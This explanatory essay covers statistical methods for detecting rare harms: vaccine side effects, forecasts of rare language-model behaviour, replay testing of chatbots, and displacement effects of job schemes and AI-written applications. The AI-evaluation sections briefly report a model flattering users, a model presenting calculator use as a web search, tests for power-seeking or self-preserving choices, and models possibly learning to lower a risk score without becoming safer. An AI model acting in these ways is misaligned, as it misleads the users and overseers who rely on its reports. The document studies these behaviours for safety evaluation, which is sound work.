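Suppose each query (a message sent to the model) has probability p of producing a fault. The chance of seeing no faults in n independent queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, since ln 0.05 is about −3. So if a test of n queries finds no faults, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in medical literature to 1975, and *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

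A test of 3,000 queries that finds no faults therefore rules out only rates above about one in 1,000. If the true rate is one in a million, the fault has a 0.3% chance of appearing in the test, but it will occur about 1,000 times in a billion queries. The developer would need to test three million queries to have a 95% chance of finding it before release.

The rule also assumes that testers recognise the fault when it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions of any trial that reports no adverse effects: how thorough the methods for detecting them were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. OpenAI's April test would have failed on the first question no matter how many users it included or how long it ran.

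### RotaShield

Medicine has a well-documented case of a harm too rare for clinical trials to establish. In 1998 the US licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants. The manufacturer withdrew it in October 1999 after investigators linked it to intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* estimates the excess at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

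Intussusception also occurs without any vaccine, in 18 to 56 of every 100,000 US infants a year, so a trial could detect a vaccine's effect only if it recorded enough cases above that rate. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the trials before licensing were not designed for this. They did include a few cases among vaccinated infants, too few to be statistically significant but enough for experts to recommend monitoring after release.

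The monitoring worked. Officials listed intussusception as a possible side effect and set up a search for it in the national database of suspected vaccine reactions. They suspended vaccination after 15 reports came in within less than a year. A later estimate in *Rotavirus Vaccines* put the risk at between one in 4,670 and one in 9,474.

The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines ran trials with more than 60,000 infants each, which *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* describes as large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's. The trials found no such risk. Studies after licensing then found a smaller risk in some countries, of one to two extra cases per 100,000 infants according to *Childhood Intussusception*. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* gives a range of one to six. If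 half the infants in a trial of 60,000 got the vaccine, a risk of one or two per 100,000 would have caused less than one extra case on average. The larger trials could detect smaller risks, at great expense, but could still miss one this small.

### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, these shares are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

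The figures don't measure harm done by ChatGPT. People have such crises without chatbots, and there is no comparison group of similar people who don't use one. The estimates are also sensitive to detection errors. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million. A detector that caught all 100 but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 ordinary messages would add about 1,000 false alarms, so ten of every eleven flags would be wrong. OpenAI warns that false positives are unavoidable and that its estimates may change materially.

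Still, 0.07% is not too rare for a company this size to study. An A/B test with 100,000 people in each group would include about 70 such users per group in any week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise in that share, from 0.07% to about 0.1%, a trial would need roughly 110,000 people per group, or less than 0.03% of ChatGPT's weekly users in total. Detection errors would increase the number of people needed, and the trial would have to run for weeks because some of these conversations lasted for months. OpenAI could still have run it, but for this level of harm, the obstacle was again that nobody was recording the outcome.

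### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has since developed a test that measures misbehaviour more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, deleted the last answer in each and had the candidate model write a new one. Another model checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers compared the resulting predictions with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations in all.

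OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half after a release, the replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The company's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, was right 54% of the time on the same categories. The replay's predictions were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

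Some prediction errors were much larger. The replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay and the live system, which engineers can probably reduce. On average, the method was also no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, because many rates hardly changed.

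A replay with a check for flattery would probably have caught the flattery in the April 2025 update, since it appeared in ordinary conversations. A replay would be less useful for harm that builds up over weeks, because it generates only one new answer per conversation. It also can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### Forecasting faults that no test has seen

Below that level, a developer needs a way to learn from tests in which nothing went wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, proposes one. A language model draws each answer partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. It measures how close the model came to the behaviour,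 whereas a single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred.

The next step is to define the risk of a whole deployment. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all n queries. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour if the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can be very different. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast how many queries will have an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%.

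All three depend mainly on the few riskiest queries, and a test of 1,000 queries will probably contain none of the one-in-a-million kind. So the method measures how fast risk rises among the riskiest queries in the test and assumes that the pattern continues. For example, if the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold narrowing of the group.

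| How rare the query is | Exponent | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.19 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which turns this pattern into a straight line. They plot the score against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher, fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extend it. The method is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. For many distributions, the highest values follow a line of this kind, but whether a given model's scores do has to be checked against data.

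### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiments covered requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used a small set of queries to forecast the risk of the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including tests of only 100 queries, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were that close.

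The remaining forecasts could be far off. The average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the others must have averaged at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was only under two percentage points. But the relative errors would still be a problem for a developer who wants to know whether a risk is one in a billion or one in a million.

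The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model seem safer than it is. A separate experiment tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, and the average error was five percentage points.

Jones and colleagues had to know the true answer to check a forecast, so their deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than their tests. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real queries change as people find new uses for a model, and attackers may adapt to it.

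### Later tests of the method

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user messages that a public dataset marks as toxic. The behaviour they forecast was beginning a reply with an offensive word. The worst-case forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 messages to 2,050 was nearly two orders of magnitude too low.

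Such forecasts can fail when a deployment contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks. Suppose that, in the example in the table, one query in 50,000 is of a different kind and triggers the behaviour half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of containing one. If it contains none, the line predicts that the worst query in a deployment of 50,000 will trigger the behaviour about one time in 100, when the true figure is one in two. Fitting the line more carefully would not help, because the common queries carry no information about the rare kind.

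Schwarzer and Niekum therefore suggest changing the model. They fine-tuned models to make the forecast more accurate while discouraging changes that raised the risk. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic messages. They tested models much smaller than the leading ones, and acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

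Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for elicitation probability, because sampling thousands of answers to each query takes a lot of computation. In another follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and corrected for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten, and the real model one time in 10,000, each such answer from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a case. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but the method needs access to the model's weights.

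They also showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. When they took only the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, the open model Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording may reveal little about how the model responds to others.

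In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events in stages, without access to a model's weights. They keep the prompts that produced the worst answers, generate variations on them, keep the variations that produced the worst answers, and repeat. They then multiply the fractions kept at each stage to get the probability. If each stage keeps a tenth, five stages reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce absurdly long answers. But the prompts are artificial strings, and the researchers say the results do not estimate how often this happens in deployment.

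Forecasting doesn't remove the need for large tests. To stay within the three orders of magnitude that Jones and colleagues checked, a developer expecting a billion queries would have to measure elicitation probabilities for a million. At 100 sampled answers per query, as in some of their experiments, that takes 100 million answers, a tenth as many as the deployment would produce. Angell and colleagues' shortcut might cut this to five to ten million. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the queries people send, which would help when those queries change.

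## Job placement in France: gains taken from other job seekers

A large enough test will find a fault that a chatbot shows once in a million messages, because the fault is in the model before release. But to measure a loss like that of the uncoached people in the town with 100 vacancies, researchers have to vary the share of people who get coaching. One of the first experiments to do this across whole labour markets took place in France.

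In 2007 the French Ministry of Labour hired private agencies to find work for graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. Each client got a personal caseworker and was supposed to have a meeting every week. An agency could earn €1,600 to €2,100 per client. It received 25% when the client enrolled, 40% if the client signed a contract for a job of at least six months, and the remaining 35% if the client was still in work six months later.

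Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested the scheme with a two-step lottery. They treated the areas of 235 public employment offices as separate small labour markets and sorted them into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, the first draw decided whether agencies in each area would approach 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the eligible job seekers. The second draw chose the individuals. Joining was voluntary, and 35% of those offered a place enrolled.

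### Why the comparison group has to live elsewhere

An ordinary trial compares people who get the help with people in the same place who don't. In the notation for outcomes at adoption share s, it measures Y(1, s) − Y(0, s). That gap has two parts:

Y(1, s) − Y(0, s) = [Y(1, s) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(0, 0) − Y(0, s)]

The gap between users and non-users combines what users gain compared with a world without the scheme and what non-users lose because the scheme exists. In the coaching town with half the job seekers coached, the 6.7-point gap consists of a 3.3-point gain for the coached and a 3.3-point loss for everyone else. The trial's measured benefit includes the harm to non-users, so a scheme that did nothing for its clients and only hurt their rivals would look like a success.

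To separate the two parts, researchers need Y(0, 0), the outcome where nobody gets the help, which they can't observe in a treated area. Crépon and colleagues measured it in the 47 areas where the agencies approached nobody, and called the job seekers there the "super control" group. The lottery that set the share for each area also mattered, because officials might otherwise have sent more help to places with fewer jobs. The poor results of untreated people there would then have looked like displacement, the loss of jobs to people who got the help.

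Economists disagree about whether displacement should happen. In the standard model of job search, firms open more vacancies when good candidates become easier to find, so extra searching creates jobs without taking any from other job seekers. In the coaching town, the number of jobs is fixed, so any job one person gains is lost to someone else. Crépon and colleagues use a model between these extremes, in which each additional worker adds less to a firm's output than the one before.

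In the model, the tightness of a labour market, θ, is the number of vacancies divided by the total search effort of the unemployed. An ordinary job seeker finds work at a rate f(θ), which rises with θ, and a counselled one at e·f(θ), where e is greater than 1. Counselling adds to total search effort. Firms respond by opening some vacancies, but too few to keep θ from falling, so ordinary job seekers find work more slowly. The model also predicts that displacement will be worse when jobs are scarce, because better searching then adds few hires.

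### Eight months after the draw

The researchers surveyed 21,431 people eight months after the lottery. About 45% said they already had a job at the time of the draw, partly because the unemployment register was out of date, so the main results cover the 11,806 who did not. In the areas without offers, about 38% of this group had a stable job when surveyed, meaning a permanent contract or a fixed-term one of at least six months. The table gives differences in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

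| Comparison | Fixed-term contract of six months or more | Any stable job |
|---|---|---|
| People with an offer, against people without one in treated areas | +2.3 (0.8) | +2.5 (1.2) |
| People without an offer in treated areas, against areas with no offers | −1.3 (0.9) | −2.1 (1.3) |
| People with an offer, against areas with no offers | +1.0 (0.8) | +0.3 (1.1) |

An ordinary trial would have produced only the top row, which shows a clear gain. The bottom row is indistinguishable from zero. But the evidence for displacement in the middle row is fairly weak. The loss of 2.1 points is significant only at the 10% level, and the loss of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance.

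Losses were much larger where jobs were scarce. Crépon and colleagues separated out areas with above-median unemployment and people who entered the experiment between April and July 2008, just before the recession. In this group, people without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in areas with no offers (standard error 3.0). For everyone else, the loss was 0.9 points and not statistically significant.

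In these weak markets, people with an offer did about a point worse than people in areas that had no offers. But they did 6.6 points better than people without an offer in the same markets, compared with 1.5 points elsewhere, so an ordinary trial would have picked out the weak markets as the best place to expand the scheme.

Other results fit the theory less well. Men with an offer gained 3.7 points relative to men without one, who lost 4.3 points. Among women, both effects were small and statistically insignificant. The researchers had not expected this difference between men and women and have no solid explanation for it. They also expected larger losses in occupations where graduates compete mostly with one another, and found them for fixed-term contracts but not for stable jobs as a whole.

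At 12 months, the advantage of people with an offer over those without one had shrunk to 1.0 point, with a standard error of 1.2, and at 20 months it was slightly negative. The ministry had hoped a first contract would lead to a permanent career, but the scheme seems only to have helped some people find work a few months sooner.

### The ordinary trial's conclusion

Most people offered a place in the scheme did not enroll, so Crépon and colleagues then calculated the effect on those who did. The calculation assumes that displacement hurts people who decline a place as much as it would have hurt participants if they had not enrolled.

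An ordinary trial would have shown 57 extra stable jobs for every 1,000 people enrolled in the scheme, but the gain was 36 when measured against areas with no offers. For every 1,000 people enrolled, the same regions had about 2,300 eligible people who were not enrolled. Their stable employment rate fell by 2.1 points, a loss of 48 jobs, so the scheme's net effect was a loss of 12 jobs per 1,000 people enrolled.

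The scheme cost €585 more per person than the regular employment service. By the ordinary trial's figures, spending €100,000 would get about ten extra people into work, each roughly four months early. That was already expensive, and when the researchers also counted the displaced job seekers, they found no overall improvement.

Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the negative estimate seriously. A rough calculation from their standard errors puts the net effect between 80 jobs lost and 55 gained per 1,000 people enrolled, so the ordinary trial's estimate of 57 gained lies just above that range. The net effect is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates used to calculate it. In a presentation in March 2012, they had calculated from earlier figures that the scheme created about twice as many jobs as it displaced.

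The loss could be larger than the experiment measured. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, and the researchers had no data on the rest, some of whom wanted the same jobs. In areas where every eligible person got an offer, eligible people were 2.0 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in areas with no offers (standard error 1.4). If the scheme had only moved jobs among eligible people, we would expect no difference. They may have taken jobs from less educated applicants, or the result may be noise.

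Even in the "100%" areas, the scheme was far from fully adopted. If 19% of young job seekers were eligible and 35% of those enrolled, it reached about 7% of all young job seekers.

### Cash in Kenya: gains that reached the neighbours

Spillovers can also be positive, and an ordinary trial then understates a scheme's effect. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied a programme run by GiveDirectly, a charity that one of the researchers co-founded. Between 2014 and 2017, the programme gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in Siaya County, in rural western Kenya. In the peak 12 months, the payments equalled about 16% of the treated villages' annual output.

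The experiment covered 653 villages. Researchers randomly assigned groups of neighbouring villages to high or low saturation, then randomly chose two-thirds of the villages in the high groups and one-third in the low groups to receive cash. In those villages, every household with a thatched roof, the charity's test of poverty, got the money. About a third of households qualified.

About a year and a half after the payments began, recipients were spending $339 (13%) a year more than they would have without the programme, and non-recipients were spending $335 more. (These are dollars adjusted for Kenya's lower prices, in which the transfer was worth $1,871.) A trial that used all the non-recipients as its control group would have found a gap of $4, and researchers might have concluded that the money no longer made any difference. Recipients probably spent more in the first months, when there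 were few surveys. Most of the gains among non-recipients went to better-off households, so a control group of poor households would have shown a larger gap.

Non-recipients' incomes rose by $225 a year, mostly from wages. Their gains did not come from borrowing, running down their savings or sharing the recipients' cash. Recipients had spent their money locally, and revenue per household at local businesses rose by 65% in villages that received cash and 48% in villages that did not.

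Egger and colleagues estimated a transfer multiplier, the total increase in local output over 29 months divided by the amount of cash handed out. The multiplier can exceed 1 because money spent locally becomes someone else's income, and part of that income is spent locally again. If people spend 76 cents of each extra dollar on things produced nearby, the total is 0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + …, or about 3.2. The researchers estimated the multiplier at 2.6 from spending and 2.5 from incomes.

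The average of the two, 2.5, has a standard error of 1.4. Egger and colleagues can fairly confidently rule out a multiplier below zero (p = 0.03), but the evidence that it exceeds 1 is weaker (p = 0.14, or 0.07 when they test the two measures jointly). Much of the uncertainty comes from the first nine months. Excluding those months' effects lowers the estimates to 2.1 from spending and 1.4 from incomes.

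Researchers collected monthly prices for 70 products in all 61 local markets to check whether the extra money had only raised prices rather than produced real gains. Prices rose by 0.1% on average, and by about 0.4% in the month when the most cash arrived near a market.

Egger and colleagues speculate that local businesses had time to spare. The average non-farm business saw 1.9 customers an hour, and a mill owner waiting for customers can grind more grain without hiring anyone. The cash in Siaya supplied the customers that businesses lacked, while counselling job seekers in France did little to create the jobs that were scarce there. Whether a scheme helps or hurts people outside it depends on what is scarce, and an ordinary trial doesn't reveal that.

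### What varying the share can show

A saturation design can measure both helpful and harmful spillovers within a market. It assumes partial interference, meaning that people in the same cluster affect one another but people in different clusters do not (*Experimentation for homogeneous policy change*, 2021). This assumption was reasonable in France, where only 17% of eligible people who found a job had to move for it. Any spillovers between areas would have made displacement look smaller than it was.

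The assumption failed in Kenya, where the average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages and people shopped across village boundaries. Comparing poor households in treated and untreated villages gave a spending gain of $294, while the estimate that allowed for cash arriving nearby was $339. Egger and colleagues accounted for the nearby cash by measuring how much reached the villages in rings around each household. This method works if effects fade with distance, but it would have missed an effect that raised incomes equally across the whole study area.

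Baird and colleagues show that the better a saturation design is at identifying spillovers, the less power it has to detect the average effect. Even the French experiment had limited power to detect spillovers. The loss to people without an offer rose as displacement predicts, from 1.2 points in the 25% areas to 2.6 in the 50% areas and 3.9 in the 75% areas. But the standard errors ran from 1.5 to 2.5, so the researchers could not rule out that the loss was the same in all three groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average loss of 2.1 points at the usual 5% level, they would have needed roughly 700 areas, about three times as many as they had. Their 235 areas already came from regions covering about half of France.

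### Effects that reach every market at once

Some effects of a policy reach the whole country, including the areas that serve as controls. The cash in Siaya came from donors abroad and amounted to less than 0.1% of Kenya's output. A national programme on the same scale would need taxes or borrowing, and the central bank might respond by raising interest rates. The multiplier of 2.5 and the price rise of 0.1% therefore describe a local programme funded from abroad. Egger and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it isolates the effect of the cash, but a government would still need to estimate the effects of the financing and any rise in interest rates.

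The omitted part can be large. In Heckman and colleagues' simulation of how tuition affects college attendance, letting wages adjust cut the rise in attendance from 5.3% to 0.46%. They were criticizing economists who had estimated the effect of tuition by comparing people in different parts of the country who faced different fees.

Randomising the subsidy across towns would make that comparison fairer but would not solve the problem. Suppose researchers subsidise every student in some towns and none in others. Graduates from the subsidised towns would look for work all over the country, so any fall in graduate pay would reach every town, and the difference between towns would still be close to 5.3%. Part of the fall would show up in the comparison if many graduates stayed near home, but a trial in a few dozen towns would hardly change the national supply of graduates.

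Effects on pay are also difficult to measure because pay adjusts over time, as one cohort after another enters the workforce. The French researchers followed people for 20 months, long enough to see the job gains vanish, but that would be too short to see graduate pay settle.

In the simulation, a $5,000 subsidy leads about 2.5% of people to go to college who otherwise would not have, but 0.3% who would have gone no longer do, because graduate pay is lower and taxes are higher. No local trial would find this second group, because they change their minds only if the policy is national. Heckman and colleagues needed a model of the whole economy to count them, and their estimate depends on that model's accuracy.

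A saturation design also needs some markets where no job seekers are treated. There may be no such markets left when everyone in a country can get the same tool on the same day, as with AI software that writes job applications.

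## Job applications written with AI: what happens when everyone uses it

The French counselling scheme reached about 7% of young job seekers. Software that writes job applications can reach almost all of them, and it also changes how much an employer can learn from an application.

The best evidence that writing help works for the people who get it predates ChatGPT. In the summer of 2021, Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton ran a trial on a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for short jobs, published as *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023). (Later papers cite the study under Wiles, the name Van Inwegen now publishes under.) Over five weeks, 480,948 people registered, and a random half of them got a writing tool. The tool, which was not generative, underlined errors and clumsy phrases in the profile that serves as a freelancer's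 CV and suggested corrections.

Among the 194,700 people who completed a profile and got the platform's approval, 3.1% of those without the tool found work within a month. The tool raised that share by about a quarter of a percentage point, a relative increase of 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%).

Van Inwegen and colleagues considered two explanations for why good writing helps job applicants. It may make it easier for employers to see what someone can do, in which case clearer CVs are good for everyone. Or employers may value good writing because weak workers struggle to produce it, in which case a tool that corrects everyone's errors would hide the difference and should leave employers disappointed. Employers' private ratings averaged 8.84 out of ten whether or not workers had been offered the tool, and the version published in *Management Science* also found no evidence that employers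 were less satisfied.

The ratings are a weaker test of hire quality than they seem, because the tool caused only about one in 14 hires in the group that had it. If those extra hires had been rated a full point lower, the group's average would have dropped by about 0.07, roughly one standard error. The trial can therefore rule out terrible extra hires, but not somewhat worse ones.

The study also can't measure displacement, as the researchers acknowledge. They expected it to be small and thought gains for newcomers at the expense of established freelancers might be welcome. But they predicted writing tools would probably "ruin" writing as a signal.

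### Why a costly letter is informative

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory behind that prediction in 1973. A signal is informative when it is harder for some people to send than for others. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast interview, Benzell and Fradkin describe a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. The tribe has no use for the dead lion, but killing one is easier for strong people, so anyone who has done it is probably strong. Once the tribe gets guns, the test no longer works because weak people can kill lions too.

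Suppose half of all applicants are able and do work worth $100 to an employer, while the other half do work worth $60. Employers compete for workers, so they pay what they expect the work to be worth. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes an able applicant $10 worth of time and anyone else $50 worth. If employers pay $100 to people who send such a letter and $60 to people who don't, the extra $40 justifies the effort only for able applicants, so employers are right to trust the letters.

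If a share s of applicants uses a free AI tool to write their letters, able applicants still send tailored letters, but some of the others now do too. Employers can't tell which letters the tool wrote, so they pay everyone who sends a tailored letter the average worth of that group to the employer.

| Share using AI (s) | Pay with a tailored letter | Pay without one | Users' average advantage over non-users | Average pay |
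|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | $100 | $60 | $20 | $80 |
| 0.5 | $87 | $60 | $13 | $80 |
| 0.9 | $81 | $60 | $11 | $80 |
| 1 | $80 | – | – | $80 |

A small trial would find that the tool raises pay by $20 on average, but at full scale the average effect is zero, with able applicants ending up with $20 less and the others with $20 more. Employers have no reason to distrust letters while only a few applicants use the tool, but once everyone uses it, they stop trusting letters and the average gain disappears. In the coaching town, by contrast, the gain disappeared because rivals got the same help.

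This example favors AI in one respect, because everyone in it gets a job. The lost information therefore costs nothing overall, and able applicants each save $10 of time. In a real market, employers who can't tell applicants apart may also hire the wrong person.

### Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looks for this change on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where applicants name a price and write a short proposal. The paper covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

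A language model graded how well proposals were tailored to the job, using nine questions worth up to two points each. Five were about whether the applicant had engaged with the particular job, for example by showing an understanding of the task, and these counted double. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal almost identical to another by the same person scored zero on the five job-specific questions. In a small check, the model's grades were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' grades were to each other.

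Before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. More tailored proposals took longer to write, even among proposals by the same person. Freelancers who spent longer on their proposals were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. This is what Spence's signaling theory predicts, although the average proposal took only about a minute and a half to write.

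By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth about $15. Proposals written with the platform's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT. Among the proposals written with the tool, those that applicants had spent longer on scored lower. A high score no longer predicted a five-star rating.

So employers had lost some, but not all, of their trust in tailored proposals. Comparing the periods doesn't show that AI writing caused the whole decline, because applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and AI may have changed which tasks employers post. The share of proposals written with AI is also uncertain. The platform's tool wrote 14% of the proposals after ChatGPT's release, but the researchers couldn't see who had used ChatGPT itself.

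### A simulated market without signals

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each freelancer in the model has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much time to spend on the proposal. Abler freelancers find writing proposals easier. The researchers estimated the abilities and costs that would make the prices and writing times in the data sensible choices. They then simulated the same market without proposals, so that employers saw only prices and characteristics such as past ratings.

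Employers in the simulation hired freelancers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The average winning bid fell by 5%. Past ratings and other visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers had to rely more on price. Able freelancers also tend to have higher costs, so it is hard for them to win on price.

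These figures come from a model in which writing takes no effort and proposals have lost all their value, whereas in the 2024 data a better-tailored proposal was still worth $15. The model also estimates ability from the time people spent on proposals, so removing proposals was bound to hurt able workers. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that the direction of this result was predictable, but say its size was not. Employers in the model can't use interviews or test tasks, and AI doesn't improve anyone's work.

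In the simulation, employers hire less able freelancers but pay them less, and their overall gain from hiring rises by less than 1%. Freelancers' gains fall by 4%, even after counting the writing time they save. If this is right, employers could remain as satisfied as those in van Inwegen's trial while able workers end up worse off.

### Gains for users while letters lose value

Freelancer.com launched its AI tool in April 2023 for members on its more expensive plans. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) compared members with and without access, before and after the launch, using 2.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job description.

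Access to the tool raised the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 0.43 percentage points from a base of 7.0%. The estimated gain from using the tool was 3.6 points. Both estimates are only about twice their standard errors, and the gain from access faded after two months. The effect on job offers was too uncertain to interpret. The release of GPT-4 a month before the tool also complicates the comparison, and the estimated effect of access doubles without an adjustment for it.

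The researchers note that applicants compete with one another, so, as in France, part of the measured gain may be callbacks that rivals lost.

Across all 5.5 million applications in the study, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%, and the link with offers by 79%, although the tool had helped write only 17% of letters. Part of this decline may be a measurement effect, because AI spread the tailoring scores more widely, so each extra point predicts less. But Galdin and Silbert adjusted for that in their own data and still found a large decline.

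Employers gave about 5% more weight to review scores when deciding whom to call back, and the share of jobs that ended in a hire did not change. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers used reviews to make up for the less informative letters. That would favour established freelancers over newcomers, whom the writing tool had helped in 2021.

Clients may also be giving more weight to price. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, a rival platform, up to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, profile information such as education, experience and ratings became about 7.8% less important for predicting who got work in the job categories most exposed to AI, compared with an unexposed category. Price became 1.1% more important. The changes were still growing when the data ended. They don't prove that signals are failing,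 because clients may just believe that AI has made freelancers' work more alike. Most of the profile information also dates from 2026, not from when clients made their choices.

In the Netherlands, 80% of firms screen applicants by their cover letters, according to a 2024 figure quoted in *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker* (Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2026). The same team at Tilburg University tested AI-assisted letters on recruiters. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardised passages that hardly influence recruiters.

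In a second experiment, recruiters valued good human-written letters more when the team told them which letters AI had helped write. Employers on Freelancer.com did not have this information. The team used ChatGPT 3.5. In an announcement that SUFE reposted as *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market*, Zaccaria argues that newer models probably have larger effects.

### When AI could make letters more informative

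Under Spence's logic, AI may or may not blur the differences between applicants. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) argue in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that the outcome depends on who benefits more from AI. In their model, the quality of a letter is the sum of the applicant's effort, expertise, a personal boost from AI and random noise. Everyone makes the same effort in equilibrium, so AI's effect on how well letters separate applicants depends on how the boost varies with expertise.

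An expert's cover letter might score 8 without AI and a novice's 4. If AI adds 1 point to the expert's letter and 4 to the novice's, they score 9 and 8 and are hard to tell apart. If it adds 4 points to the expert's and 1 to the novice's, they score 12 and 5, further apart than without AI.

Application letters can become less informative even if AI helps experts slightly more than novices, because the boost also differs between people for reasons unrelated to expertise, which adds noise. Suppose expertise, the boost and the noise already in letters all vary by the same amount. Without AI, letters account for half of the variation in expertise. With AI, they account for a third if the boost is unrelated to expertise. Letters become more informative than they were only if the correlation between expertise and the boost exceeds about 0.37, and at 0.8 they account for 70%. In principle, letters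 could also become more informative if AI lifted novices far above experts, because employers who knew this could prefer the worse letters.

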